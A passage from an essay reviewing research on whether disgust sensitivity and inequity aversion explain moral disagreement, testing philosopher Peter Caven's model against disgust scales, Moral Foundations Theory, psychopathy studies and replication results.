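# How disgust sensitivity and inequity aversion shape differences in moral concepts and values

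## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to judge things right or wrong. One of its long-standing problems is why people with similar upbringings still disagree. Ruth and Owen, for example, grew up in the same town and went to the same school. Ruth thinks casual sex is wrong, even between adults who both want it and take precautions, while Owen sees nothing wrong with it. They also disagree about money. Owen thinks a just country has to tax large fortunes and redistribute the proceeds, but Ruth thinks people who got their wealth honestly wrong nobody by keeping it. They may well agree about the facts, such as how often casual partners pass on infections and how much a wealth tax would raise.

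In his doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, *Moral Disagreement* (2015), the philosopher Peter Caven argued that people differ in how strongly certain situations move them, and that these differences in feeling shape their morals. This offers an explanation for moral disagreement other than ignorance or selfishness, which people may be tempted to blame when others disagree with them. In his account, people with a strong disgust response tend to understand moral purity as refraining from certain sexual practices, and they give sexual purity more weight than others do. People with a strong aversion to inequity tend to think that justice necessarily involves redistributing wealth, and they give more weight to equality. Caven traced the differences in feeling partly to genes and partly to experiences that differ even between people with the same background.

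He meant this as a partial explanation and a claim about tendencies, so one person who is easily disgusted but sexually permissive does not refute it. The claim also does not link the two feelings, and a person can be easily disgusted and also hate unequal shares. If Ruth and Owen agree on the facts and neither is reasoning badly, their disagreement is what Caven calls fundamental, and more information will not settle it.

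### Dispositions, emotions and beliefs

An affective disposition is a lasting tendency to respond to a kind of situation with a certain feeling, at a certain strength. It differs from an emotion roughly as a short temper differs from a fit of anger. People who are easily disgusted keep that disposition while they sleep, and people with a weaker one will still feel sick if they open a foul enough refrigerator. The distinction matters for the evidence because an experimenter can use a bad smell to make a roomful of people feel disgust for five minutes without changing how easily they are disgusted in general. There is some direct evidence that such tendencies last. Olatunji, Adams and colleagues found in *The Three Domains of Disgust Scale* that scores on a disgust questionnaire were reliable on retesting over 12 weeks, which is long enough to rule out a passing mood but not slow change over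 years.

A disposition also differs from a moral belief. Owen might find some sexual practice revolting but still think it entirely permissible. Caven thinks this is common in liberal Western societies, where people usually treat their dislike of harm or unfairness as a sign that something is wrong but often discount their disgust. He quotes the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, who wrote that disgust, even at a sexual act, "is not in itself a moral judgment". Something has to turn the feeling into a value, and in Caven's own Two-stage Enculturated Affect (TEA) model, culture builds the values and feelings give them their force.

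### Measuring disgust

Disgust sensitivity is how easily and how strongly a person feels disgust, and psychologists mostly measure it by asking people. The terminology is not quite settled. The clinical study *Disgust in anorexia nervosa* scored how readily people feel disgust ("propensity") separately from how awful they find the feeling ("sensitivity"), while research on morality usually combines the two.

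The questionnaires have faults that bear on Caven's claim. The original Disgust Scale, from 1994, had 32 items, four of them about sex. In two of those four, respondents marked as true or false that homosexual activities are immoral and that it is immoral to seek sexual pleasure from animals, which are moral judgments rather than reports of disgust. If a researcher using this scale found that high scorers were stricter about sex, that would be partly because the scale itself measured strictness about sex. A 2007 revision dropped the sexual items and kept others, such as one about maggots on meat in a garbage pail. But in seven of its 25 items, respondents rate how much something would "bother" or "upset" them, and Tybur, Çınar and colleagues (2018), in *Why do people vary in disgust?*, suspect that this wording picks up general anxiousness. In one student sample, the revised scale correlated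 with neuroticism at 0.46, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlations for a newer questionnaire without such wording are mostly between 0.10 and 0.15.

That newer questionnaire is the Three-Domain Disgust Scale. Tybur, Lieberman and Griskevicius, in *Microbes, Mating, and Morality* (2009), built it by asking 14 people to list things they found disgusting, cutting the 105 answers to 58, and having 160 students rate each one. They then looked at which ratings rose and fell together. Three clusters emerged: signs of infection, sexual acts and partners, and wrongdoing such as theft. The same clusters appeared among 1,118 adults from every US state. The final version has seven items for each domain, which respondents rate from 0 (not at all disgusting) to 6 (extremely disgusting). These are the average scores of the 507 students who took it:

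| Domain | Sample items | All (standard deviation) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Stepping on dog poop; seeing mold on old leftovers | 3.87 (1.19) | 3.76 | 3.94 |
| Sexual | Taking someone you just met back to your room for sex; watching a pornographic video | 3.31 (1.52) | 2.19 | 4.03 |
| Moral | Stealing from a neighbor; deceiving a friend | 3.70 (1.14) | 3.53 | 3.81 |

Pathogen and sexual disgust correlated at only 0.38 in this sample, so people who are strongly disgusted by mold are often not strongly disgusted by a one-night stand. Caven's phrase "a strong disgust response" could therefore mean either of two different things. The gap between men and women is very large for sexual disgust and tiny for pathogen disgust, so any study that relates sexual disgust to sexual morals has to account for this sex difference.

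Another difficulty is that questions about sexual disgust overlap with questions about sexual morality. Someone who says that casual sex disgusts them has nearly said that they object to it, so a correlation between the two is not very surprising. Pathogen disgust is a stronger test, because if people who are disgusted by mold also condemn casual sex, overlapping questions can't be the reason.

Moral disgust is of little use for testing the claim, because a person disgusted by theft presumably already thinks theft is wrong. Some psychologists doubt that it is disgust at all, and suspect that people who call a moral offense disgusting are just using a strong word. Tybur and colleagues reply with brain-imaging studies in which physically disgusting acts and moral offenses activated some of the same regions. Inbar and Pizarro, in *Pollution and Purity in Moral and Political Judgment*, object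 that in one of those studies the stories meant to provoke moral indignation often contained something physically disgusting, such as a dead cockroach floating on a soap pan.

### Inequity aversion

Economists study the dislike of unequal outcomes mainly by seeing what people will give up to avoid them. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), gave the standard definition: inequity-averse people will sacrifice some of their own material payoff to move toward a more equitable outcome. They may dislike having less than another person (disadvantageous inequity) or having more (advantageous inequity). Someone who dislikes having less may refuse a stranger's offer of $1 out of $10, even though refusing leaves both of them with nothing. A person who is bothered by having more may hand over some of the surplus. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has a separate term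 for each kind of inequity, and they assumed that having less generally bothers people more than having more. They cite an earlier experiment in which people ranked possible payoffs for themselves and another person. Participants strongly disliked getting less than the other person, and many also disliked getting more, though not as strongly.

Inequity aversion does not lead directly to support for a wealth tax. In Fehr and Schmidt's version, it is self-centered, meaning that people compare their own share with the shares of others and are not troubled by inequality among those others. Owen mostly objects to inequality among people he will never meet. "Equitable" also need not mean "equal". People judge a share against some reference point, and Fehr and Schmidt use an equal split because their subjects are strangers given their roles by chance. Outside the laboratory, someone who thinks that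 harder work deserves more pay could find an equal split inequitable. Caven therefore also has to assume that equality is the reference point to get from inequity aversion to Owen's view of justice.

The two dispositions may overlap in practice. Inbar and Pizarro describe an experiment in which people were offered $1 out of $10. They reported disgust at the offers and showed it in their faces, and the more disgust they felt, the more likely they were to refuse.

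### Concept and weight

Caven defines a value as a set of considerations that a person takes as a reason in its own right. Rules serve values, as the rule against lying serves honesty. The claim covers two ways in which a value can vary from person to person.

A moral concept is a person's understanding of a moral notion, including which acts fall under it. Suppose Ruth and Owen both say purity matters. Ruth thinks a one-night stand violates it, while Owen thinks purity means keeping drugs out of one's body and has nothing to do with sex. They have different concepts of purity. A value weight is how much a value counts with a person when it conflicts with other values. Suppose now that Owen agrees a one-night stand is impure, but thinks this is trivial compared with people's freedom to run their own lives. He and Ruth then share a concept of purity but give it different weights. In both cases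 Owen tells a survey that casual sex is fine, so asking only whether it is wrong cannot show whether he differs from Ruth in concept or in weight. Most of Caven's thesis is about weights. He also makes the more ambitious claim that feelings change the concepts themselves, which needs separate evidence.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Much of the evidence on purity and fairness comes from work on Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and Joseph set out in 2004. In this theory, moral judgment rests on several kinds of concern, originally five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each is an evolved readiness to react to certain social situations with certain emotions, and each culture builds its own virtues on these concerns. Purity grew out of the need to avoid microbes and parasites, and its characteristic emotion is disgust. Fairness grew out of the benefits of cooperating with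 people outside the family, and its characteristic emotions are anger, gratitude and guilt.

Researchers have used the theory's Moral Foundations Questionnaire in hundreds of studies. The first version, from 2011, had 30 items. After collecting data from 25 populations, Atari, Haidt and colleagues replaced it with a 36-item version in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). The new version splits fairness into equality, the concern that people end up with much the same, and proportionality, the concern that rewards match contributions. A person can score high on both or on neither. The distinction applies to Ruth and Owen, who could each sincerely claim to be defending fairness.

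The wording of the items matters here as much as it does in the disgust scales, because when a measure of a value includes feelings, some correlation between the two is built in. The 2011 version's purity items included the statement that people should not do disgusting things even when nobody gets hurt, so disgust was part of the measure of purity. In the 2023 version, three of the six purity items concern sex: chastity, virginity until marriage, and unease at an acquaintance's unusual but harmless fetish. The other three concern the body as a temple, foul language and natural medicines. One equality item is about being upset that some compatriots are much richer than others, which is close to a measure of inequity aversion.

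### The links in the claim

Caven's claim breaks into five links, each of which researchers can test separately:

1. People differ, in a lasting way, in disgust sensitivity and in inequity aversion.
2. These differences go with differences in moral values: disgust with purity, inequity aversion with equality.
3. The feelings help to cause the values.
4. The feelings change what people understand by purity and justice, as well as how much these count.
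5. The differences in feeling come partly from genes and partly from the non-shared environment, meaning everything that makes twins who grew up together differ, chance included.

A survey can show that disgust and purity are correlated without showing why. Ruth may have learned what to find disgusting from her morals, or a religious upbringing may have given her both. Inbar and Pizarro distinguish three roles that researchers have given disgust in moral judgment. It may be a consequence of judging something wrong, an amplifier that makes wrong acts seem worse, or a moralizer that makes people see a morally neutral act, such as smoking, as a moral matter. Caven needs disgust to be at least an amplifier. If it is to change which acts count as impure, he probably also needs it to be something like a moralizer, the version for which Inbar and Pizarro found the least support. Experiments on amplification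 also tend to provoke disgust on the spot, so they test a passing emotion, and applying their results to people who have been easily disgusted all their lives requires a further inference.

Disgust sensitivity could be heritable, meaning that part of the variation among people is associated with genetic differences, without affecting anyone's morals. Caven based his argument for a genetic contribution largely on twin studies of political ideology. He reasoned that genes do not code for ideologies, so they more plausibly work through general tendencies such as affective dispositions. This is an inference, and genes could influence ideology in other ways. The evidence for pathogen disgust is more direct. In a sample of female Finnish twins that Tybur and colleagues describe in their 2018 review, about half of the variation was associated with genes, half with the non-shared environment, and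 none with the home environment the twins shared.

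## How could a feeling become a moral value?

A toothache feels bad, but nobody thinks it is morally wrong. If feelings shape values, something has to turn a bad feeling into a judgment that someone acted wrongly. To explain how this happens, Caven built the TEA model from two earlier theories that he thought were incomplete.

### What Caven took from Nichols and Haidt

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in *Sentimental Rules* (2004) that a moral judgment requires both a rule and a feeling. People learn rules about what is allowed, mostly from those around them. They treat a rule as serious and binding everywhere if it forbids something that upsets people anyway, such as hitting. They see a rule against wearing pajamas to school as a mere convention, because what it forbids upsets hardly anyone. A toothache is bad but not morally wrong, because it breaks no rule.

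Nichols also thought that feelings affect which rules last. People remember emotionally charged material better, and they are more likely to pass on a rule they remember. As Caven recounts, Nichols tested this on table manners, using the rules in an etiquette manual that Erasmus published in 1530. Coders who did not know his hypothesis recorded whether each rule forbade something disgusting, such as spitting or vomiting, and whether it still holds today. More than 90% of the disgust-related rules had survived, compared with about 30% of the others. However, this evidence comes from one manual, and rules against spitting may also have lasted because they help to prevent disease.

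Caven accepted most of this but found three gaps in it. Nichols treated the feelings as innate and said little about whether upbringing changes them. He concentrated on harm and disgust, although rules about fairness also exist almost everywhere. And he explained where rules come from without explaining the values they serve.

Haidt's Moral Foundations Theory helps with all three. Haidt compared the foundations to taste buds. Everyone has much the same receptors, but someone who grew up on heavily spiced food may find macaroni and cheese bland. Similarly, each culture develops some of the moral reactions that children are prepared for and neglects others. Caven complained that, apart from storytelling, Haidt was vague about how culture does this. Haidt also attributed moral diversity to differences in upbringing and culture, which explains little about how Ruth and Owen differ, since their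 upbringing and culture were much the same.

### The TEA model, step by step

The model starts from feelings that nearly all humans develop easily, such as distress at another person's pain or disgust at bodily waste. Culture can make such a feeling stronger or weaker. In Caven's example, people who grow up in a strict hierarchy feel more contempt when someone is rude to a superior than people from an egalitarian community do. Culture can also add new triggers for the feeling. The Indian caste system associated the lowest castes with feces, so members of higher castes came to feel disgust at the people themselves.

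Culture also teaches people whether to treat a feeling as a moral reason. A person can feel something strongly and still dismiss it, as many Western liberals do with their disgust at other people's sex lives. Values develop from the feelings that a community both cultivates and takes seriously. Rules that serve an established value are easier to remember and seem more important, so they are more likely to appear and to last. The next generation's feelings then develop in an environment that includes those rules.

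Caven illustrates this with the Moriori of the Chatham Islands, near New Zealand. After a series of wars between tribes, a chief named Nunuku-whenua made a law against violence. Caven supposes that the first people to live under the law gave it little weight, but that their descendants, who grew up with it, found violence more repellent and trusted that reaction more. When Maori invaded in 1835, the Moriori elders decided that the law ruled out armed resistance, and the invaders conquered and enslaved their people. Caven contrasts the Moriori with the Yanomami of South America, who reportedly praise violence. He thinks their upbringing weakens their aversion to violence and teaches them to disregard what remains.

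The story illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it, because nobody measured how the Moriori felt about violence before or after Nunuku's law. It also begins with a law rather than a feeling. Caven leaves open how such changes start, though he suggests that powerful people may push their group toward norms that suit their own dispositions.

### Why people in the same culture differ

So far this explains differences between societies. To explain the difference between Ruth and Owen, Caven adds that people in the same society differ in how strongly they feel things, and that the weight they give a value depends on how strongly they feel about what it concerns. Suppose a manager has to divide a bonus between two employees who did the same work, one of whom is miserable because his wife has just left him. Compassion favors giving him more, and equality favors an even split. The manager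 may care about both, as most people in her society do. She will tend to put compassion first if other people's distress bothers her more than unequal shares do, and equality first if it bothers her less.

Whichever she chooses, she may feel that she has lost something. Caven takes this regret as a sign that values rest on separate feelings, so satisfying one feeling does not reduce the other.

A feeling can also affect moral judgment in a culture that doesn't accept it as a reason. In a study by Haidt, people read about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and are happy about it afterward. Participants tended to condemn this at once and then cite birth defects or emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many still condemned it after running out of reasons. Caven thinks disgust probably led them to condemn it, and that they cited harm because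 their culture does not accept disgust as a reason. But participants may not have believed that the siblings would be fine.

This flexibility makes the model hard to refute, because it can attribute disgusted people's condemnation of an act to their disgust, and a lack of condemnation to a culture that taught them to discount the feeling. The model predicts more firmly that, among people who share a culture and take a feeling equally seriously, those who feel it more strongly should give the related value more weight. But even people in the same country may not take a feeling equally seriously. Caven cites research suggesting that liberals and conservatives sometimes have similar emotional reactions, which liberals then set aside. If that is what separates Owen from Ruth, they could be equally easily disgusted but differ in how seriously they take their disgust.

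### Three rival accounts

The philosopher Jesse Prinz gives feelings an even larger role than Caven does. In his emotional constructivism, moral concepts consist of emotions such as guilt and blame, and culture can attach those emotions to almost anything. Culture can blend basic emotions, as when anger and disgust combine into contempt, or connect an old emotion to new triggers. Prinz writes that "we could teach people to value the recreational torture of small babies". If he is right, people's morals differ because of their experiences, and inborn differences in feeling matter little.

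Caven replies that some emotional lessons are much easier to learn than others. In a 1966 experiment, rats quickly learned to avoid flavored water that made them sick, and lights and noises that came with pain. They did not learn to avoid flavored water that came with pain, or lights and noises that came with sickness. People similarly learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers. This is good evidence that emotional learning has biases, but fear of snakes is very different from a view about justice. Caven takes a more relevant example from Haidt. The Israeli kibbutzim were communes that tried to replace favoritism toward family with equal concern for everyone, and they had trouble making the change last. Prinz accepts that some values are easier to teach than others, so he and Caven disagree about how much this matters.

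John Mikhail, a legal scholar, gives genes a much larger role in morality and feelings a much smaller one. His theory of universal moral grammar borrows from Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with the basic principles of language. His evidence comes from trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone acts in a way that kills one. Even young children give similar answers, which seem to depend on subtle distinctions, such as whether a death is a means to an end or a side effect. Since nobody teaches children these distinctions, Mikhail concludes that they are inborn. He considers emotion a by-product of moral judgment.

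On this account, people who agree on the facts should mostly agree on the verdict. But Caven points out that people in Mikhail's own surveys disagree a good deal, especially on the less standard cases. The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that inborn principles may have blanks for each culture to fill in, so that "do not harm X" might cover only one's family or every living creature. That could explain why societies differ, but not why Ruth and Owen do, since they grew up with the same blanks filled in. Caven adds that feelings come in degrees, as value weights do, whereas a person either has a principle or lacks it. I think this is his best argument against Mikhail, although the two accounts are partly compatible. An inborn grammar might let people work out who did what to whom, and whether it was on purpose, while feelings determine how much it matters.

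Rationalists reverse the order of feeling and judgment. They think Ruth is disgusted by casual sex largely because she thinks it is wrong. The philosopher Joshua May holds that reasoning grounds moral judgment (Fu, 2023, *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*). According to *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018), May reviewed experiments that provoke disgust and concluded in 2014 that disgust only sometimes influences moral thought, and then slightly. If he is right, moral differences should come mainly from how people reason and what they believe, for instance about who gets hurt. Easily disgusted people might still be stricter about sex, but the link should largely disappear among people who hold the same beliefs about harm, whereas the TEA model implies that it should remain.

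Caven compared his model with Prinz's and Mikhail's but not with a rationalism like May's, which is probably the more serious challenge. Nichols has since moved some way toward rationalism. Fu reports that in Nichols's 2021 account, people acquire moral norms through general-purpose rational learning, though emotion still plays a significant part. Fu concludes that emotions are important to moral thinking but that moral judgment does not rest on them.

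### Evidence from the moral/conventional task

Much of the evidence for Nichols's view, and so for the TEA model, comes from a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed in the 1970s. An experimenter describes a child hitting another child, or wearing pajamas to school, and asks whether it was wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or in another place or at another time, and why. By age four, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children say that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, but that wearing pajamas to school is wrong only where there is a rule against it.

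Nichols used this test to check whether feelings explain the difference. He described a dinner guest, Bill, who spits in his water glass before drinking from it. Participants judged this much as they judged hitting, and many said it would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. Participants with high disgust sensitivity rated it as more serious and were less likely to think the hosts' permission would make it acceptable. This is close to what Caven needs because it connects a judgment to a lasting disposition, not just a passing feeling.

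The result did not hold up well. Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and also asked whether Bill's behavior had negatively affected anyone, which Nichols had not done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% said it had affected the other guests, and these participants were more likely to reject the hosts' permission. The researchers also suspected that reading about Bill had influenced people's answers to the disgust questionnaire, so in a second experiment they gave the questionnaire two weeks before people read the story. Disgust sensitivity then no longer predicted whether people thought the act would be wrong regardless of local norms, but beliefs about harm still did.

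A rationalist would expect that pattern, and it removes one of the few results that tied disgust sensitivity directly to this kind of moral judgment. It does not refute the TEA model, though, since people can agree that an act would be wrong everywhere and still disagree about how much it matters, and most of Caven's claims are about how much things matter.

### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths seem to offer a natural test, because they usually reason normally but respond weakly to other people's distress. In a study published in 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of Turiel's task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all in custody for murder or manslaughter. Unlike the other offenders, the psychopaths did not tell moral from conventional wrongs in the usual way. Blair also found that autistic children, who often struggle to work out what others are thinking, could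 draw the distinction. Caven, following Nichols, concluded that moral judgment depends more on feeling than on working out what others are thinking.

But Blair's psychopaths tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable even with permission, as *Psychopaths and blame* points out. Someone who feels nothing about hitting should make the opposite mistake and treat it like wearing pajamas, which is fine if the teacher allows it. Prisoners who wanted to make a good impression might well say that everything on the list was unacceptable.

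Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore changed the format in 2012 to make strategic answers less likely, and tested 109 offenders. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did. The sample was much larger than Blair's, so the result should count for more, but it doesn't settle the matter. According to *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought*, the offenders had to pick out acts that society considers morally wrong, and a person can know what society thinks without caring about it.

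Later work suggests that emotional deficits make some difference to moral judgment, but a smaller and messier one than Blair's results implied:

- *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy pull moral decisions in opposite directions, which may be why total scores often predict nothing.
- *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits affect judgments about causing distress, and argues that standard dilemmas miss this because they test abstract principles.
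- *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. Its results suggest that psychopathy goes with differences in both.

A 2013 review by Jana Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concluded that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgment "seem subtle". This counts against the idea that people cannot grasp morality without the right feelings. Caven's account of disagreement requires only that stronger feelings make a value count for more, which is compatible with subtle effects. But psychopathy mostly bears on harm, so it provides very little evidence about whether disgust supports purity or inequity aversion supports equality.

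The task itself is also open to doubt. Most studies used schoolyard offenses, and when researchers tried adult ones such as slavery and whipping, the answers often didn't follow the usual pattern, although critics dispute these researchers' methods. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris questions whether moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment at all. The TEA model could still hold without a sharp line between morality and convention. But Caven also used the task to argue against Prinz that cultures agree on which sorts of rules are moral more than social necessity alone can explain, and that argument depends on the task being valid.

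### The argument from genes

Caven's other main argument against Prinz is that differences in feeling are partly genetic, but his evidence for this is thin. He argues that because natural selection needs inherited variation, we should expect people to vary genetically in their emotions, as in everything else. He also cites the psychologist Eric Turkheimer's "first law" of behavioral genetics, that all human behavioral traits are heritable, and a 2013 study of about 600 pairs of twins that found political ideology strongly heritable. From this he infers that emotional dispositions are partly genetic too.

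None of this evidence measures disgust sensitivity or inequity aversion, and the twin study would have produced the same results if genes influenced politics through religiosity or a taste for novelty. Caven can infer heritable feelings from heritable politics only by assuming that feelings shape people's politics, which is a large part of what he is trying to show. Turkheimer's law doesn't help him choose between these explanations, because if every trait is heritable, religiosity and a taste for novelty are too.

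Caven also doubts that personal experience could produce as much disagreement as we see, because the surrounding culture would keep drawing people back toward shared views. But another of Turkheimer's laws is that genes and families leave a substantial part of the variation in complex behavior unexplained. Whatever does explain it, whether friends, accidents or luck, may be enough to make Ruth and Owen differ, even if their genes contribute little.

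## Do easily disgusted people give more weight to purity?

The TEA model predicts that easily disgusted people will care more about purity than others in their culture. Psychologists usually look for this link by giving people a disgust questionnaire and asking them how wrong certain acts are, or how much purity matters to them. They have repeatedly found a modest link, but they disagree about what it means.

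*Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 results from 72,443 people. The correlation between disgust sensitivity and moral judgment averaged 0.23 across all kinds of each. It was higher for sexual disgust than for pathogen disgust, and higher for purity than for other moral concerns. *Disgust Sensitivity Is Primarily Associated With Purity-Based Moral Judgments* (Brandt, Wagemans and Zeelenberg, 2018) compared different kinds of wrongdoing in five studies with 1,104 participants. Disgust sensitivity correlated at 0.40 with condemning purity violations, and at 0.07 to 0.27 with condemning violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and liberty.

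Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, which is about 5% for 0.23 and 16% for 0.40. If the scores are normally distributed and we pick two people at random, the more easily disgusted one will also be stricter about purity about 57% of the time at 0.23 and 63% of the time at 0.40, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

The real link could be somewhat stronger than this, because people answer questionnaires inconsistently, which pulls correlations toward zero. It could also be weaker, because some disgust and purity questionnaires cover nearly the same things.

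### Body odor and purity violations

One way to avoid that overlap is to measure disgust at something unrelated to morals. In *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity*, Liuzza, Olofsson and colleagues (2019) asked 632 people, recruited online, how disgusting they would find body odors in situations such as standing next to a stranger whose T-shirt reeks of sweat. The participants then read eight short scenes and rated how wrong each was and how angry and disgusted it made them. Four scenes involved harm, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. The other four involved violations of purity, such as a man having sex with a frozen chicken and then cooking it for dinner. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they published their predictions and planned analyses beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering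 results afterward.

Body-odor disgust correlated at 0.39 with judging the purity violations wrong, almost exactly what Brandt and colleagues had found. But people more disgusted by body odor also condemned the harmful acts more, and the extra effect on purity was tiny. A one-standard-deviation difference in body-odor disgust widened the gap between purity and harm ratings by about 0.06 standard deviations.

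Some of the predictions failed. The researchers expected people who were sensitive to smells to react to purity violations with disgust in particular, but their anger rose slightly more than their disgust. This may be because most people's disgust was already near the top of the scale, averaging 6.02 out of 7. The extra effect on purity judgments also disappeared when the researchers controlled for pathogen disgust. This shouldn't trouble Caven much, since the two disgust questionnaires correlated at 0.69 and measure nearly the same disposition. A more serious problem, which Liuzza and colleagues acknowledge, is that some people may give extreme answers to everything.

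### Attitudes toward sexual minorities

Caven thinks many people in liberal societies feel disgust at other people's sex lives and discount it. If so, their disgust might show up in reactions they don't think of as moral judgments. Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues looked for such reactions in *Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Intuitive Disapproval of Gays* (2009), using an earlier finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if they think it is bad. Twenty-two students read about a director whose music video had the side effect of encouraging gay men to French-kiss in public, and another 22 read the same story about "couples". The students then said whether the director had encouraged the kissing intentionally, and filled in a disgust questionnaire with the items about sex removed.

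The more easily disgusted students were, the more they saw the director's encouragement of gay kissing as intentional, with a correlation of 0.72. There was no such link when the director encouraged couples to kiss. Yet disgust sensitivity did not predict whether students said the director had done wrong, and most saw nothing wrong with gay men kissing in public. In another study, 82 students sorted words and pictures as fast as they could, and the more easily disgusted ones showed less favorable automatic associations with gay people.

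These results seemed to show that people feel disgust and then overrule it. However, *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the director study with 7,117 people and found correlations of only 0.12 for gay men and 0.07 for couples. Unlike the original study, it also found that easily disgusted people were more likely to say openly that the director was wrong to make the video, with correlations of 0.27 for gay men and 0.22 for couples. So disgust sensitivity was linked to disapproval of public kissing in general. This supports a link between disgust and sexual purity, but it undermines the evidence that people feel disgust and overrule it. *Many Labs 2* did not repeat the sorting study.

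The largest single survey here comes from van Leeuwen, Inbar and colleagues (2022), in *Disgust sensitivity relates to attitudes toward gay men and lesbian women*. They asked 11,200 heterosexual adults in 31 countries how warm or cold they felt toward various groups. They measured only pathogen disgust, partly because collaborators in several countries feared that questions about sexual disgust would offend people. As a result, the disgust questions overlapped very little with sexual morality. These are the correlations between pathogen disgust and coldness toward each group:

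| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Lesbian women | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Prostitutes | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Sexually promiscuous people | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The correlation between disgust sensitivity and coldness was 0.07 for atheists and 0.04 for both politicians and farmers, and disgust did not predict coldness toward lawyers. Coldness toward the other groups accounted for about 92% of the link between disgust and coldness toward gay men, and coldness toward prostitutes and promiscuous people made up more than half of the total. Easily disgusted people seem to be slightly colder toward anyone they associate with breaking traditional sexual rules. But coldness toward atheists made up another 29%, which suggests that religion or tradition may also be involved. The link between disgust and antigay attitudes remained when the researchers controlled for either one.

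People who are disgusted by mold tend to feel colder toward people who have a lot of casual sex. But the link is weak, and even at a correlation of 0.15, the more easily disgusted of two women would be the colder one only about 55% of the time. Feeling cold toward promiscuous people is also not quite the same as thinking they do wrong.

According to the TEA model, culture teaches people whether to treat disgust as a moral reason, so disgust should matter more where the culture disapproves of homosexuality. Van Leeuwen and colleagues surveyed countries with very different laws on same-sex relationships, and the laws made no detectable difference to the link between disgust sensitivity and attitudes toward gay men and lesbians. The link did vary by region. For attitudes toward gay men, it was weakest in Britain and culturally related countries such as the United States, where it was not clearly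 different from zero. The meta-analyses in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (2025), which cover morality more broadly, found a stronger link with disgust in Western cultures than in Asian and Eastern ones. Neither pattern gives the model much support. But laws are a crude measure of whether people trust their disgust, and none of these researchers measured that trust directly.

Political views could also produce a link between disgust and purity. Inbar, Pizarro and Bloom found in *Conservatives are more easily disgusted than liberals* that easily disgusted Americans hold more conservative attitudes, especially on issues related to purity. If the link exists only because conservatives learn both to feel disgust and to value purity, it should disappear among people with the same politics. *Disgust sensitivity relates to moral foundations independent of political ideology* (2017)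 still found the link after controlling for ideology in a sample of about 2,500 people.

### Sexual disgust and sexual strategy

That 2017 study also examined the kinds of disgust separately. Sexual disgust predicted every moral foundation except fairness, and it predicted purity most strongly. Pathogen disgust had only small effects, on loyalty, authority and purity. *Pathogens or Promiscuity?* (Donner, Chagas-Bastos and colleagues, 2023) found a sharper difference among 2,718 people in Australia, the United States and Brazil. People high in one kind of disgust tend to be high in the other, so the researchers statistically removed this overlap. Only sexual disgust was then linked to valuing loyalty, authority and purity, and the link was strong.

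This is a problem for Caven, because sexual disgust overlaps more with sexual morality than the other measures do. Liuzza and colleagues left sexual disgust out of their study because they considered it "trivially related to moral judgment". Pathogen disgust has much less of this overlap, but its link with purity seems small, and may be zero once sexual disgust is taken into account.

However, controlling for sexual disgust could hide a real effect. If people who fear infection come to find casual sex disgusting, and condemn it for that reason, then pathogen disgust influences their morals through sexual disgust, and controlling for sexual disgust would remove that influence from the results. The correlations alone cannot show whether this happens.

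Some evolutionary psychologists think that sexual disgust and sexual morals both come from a person's sexual strategy, roughly whether they seek one long-term partner or several short-term ones. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, drawing partly on earlier work by Tybur, explain how this might work. A man who devotes himself to one partner and her children loses a great deal if the children aren't his, as does a woman who depends on one partner if he leaves. Both are safer if the people around them are monogamous too, so they have reason to support rules against casual sex.

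On this view, Ruth may both feel disgusted by casual sex and condemn it because she has built her life around a lasting marriage. Changing how easily she is disgusted might then leave her morals as they were. But the strategy could also work through disgust. Few people calculate the risk that a permissive society poses to their marriage, and Ruth may simply find casual sex repellent and judge it wrong for that reason. In that case, her sexual strategy explains why she is easily disgusted, and the TEA model can still explain how that disgust affects her values.

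Comparing people with the same sexual strategy could help separate these possibilities. If those who feel more sexual disgust are still stricter, the strategy cannot be the whole explanation. Purity violations that have little to do with promiscuity are also a useful test, because wanting to protect one's marriage is no reason to condemn the man with the frozen chicken. People who were disgusted by sweaty T-shirts condemned such violations more than others did.

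### Strong feelings of any kind

Disgust may have no special role, and people who feel anything strongly may also judge everything strongly. In the first study in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, Landy and Piazza tested this idea by asking 202 people to judge high-school students who had wronged someone, broken a school rule or merely been foolish. One foolish student, for example, left his raincoat at home because he disliked how it looked, and got soaked. Disgust sensitivity correlated about equally with how wrong people thought all three kinds of behavior were, at 0.30 for moral offenses, 0.32 for rule-breaking and 0.31 for foolish acts, even though the foolish acts weren't moral offenses.

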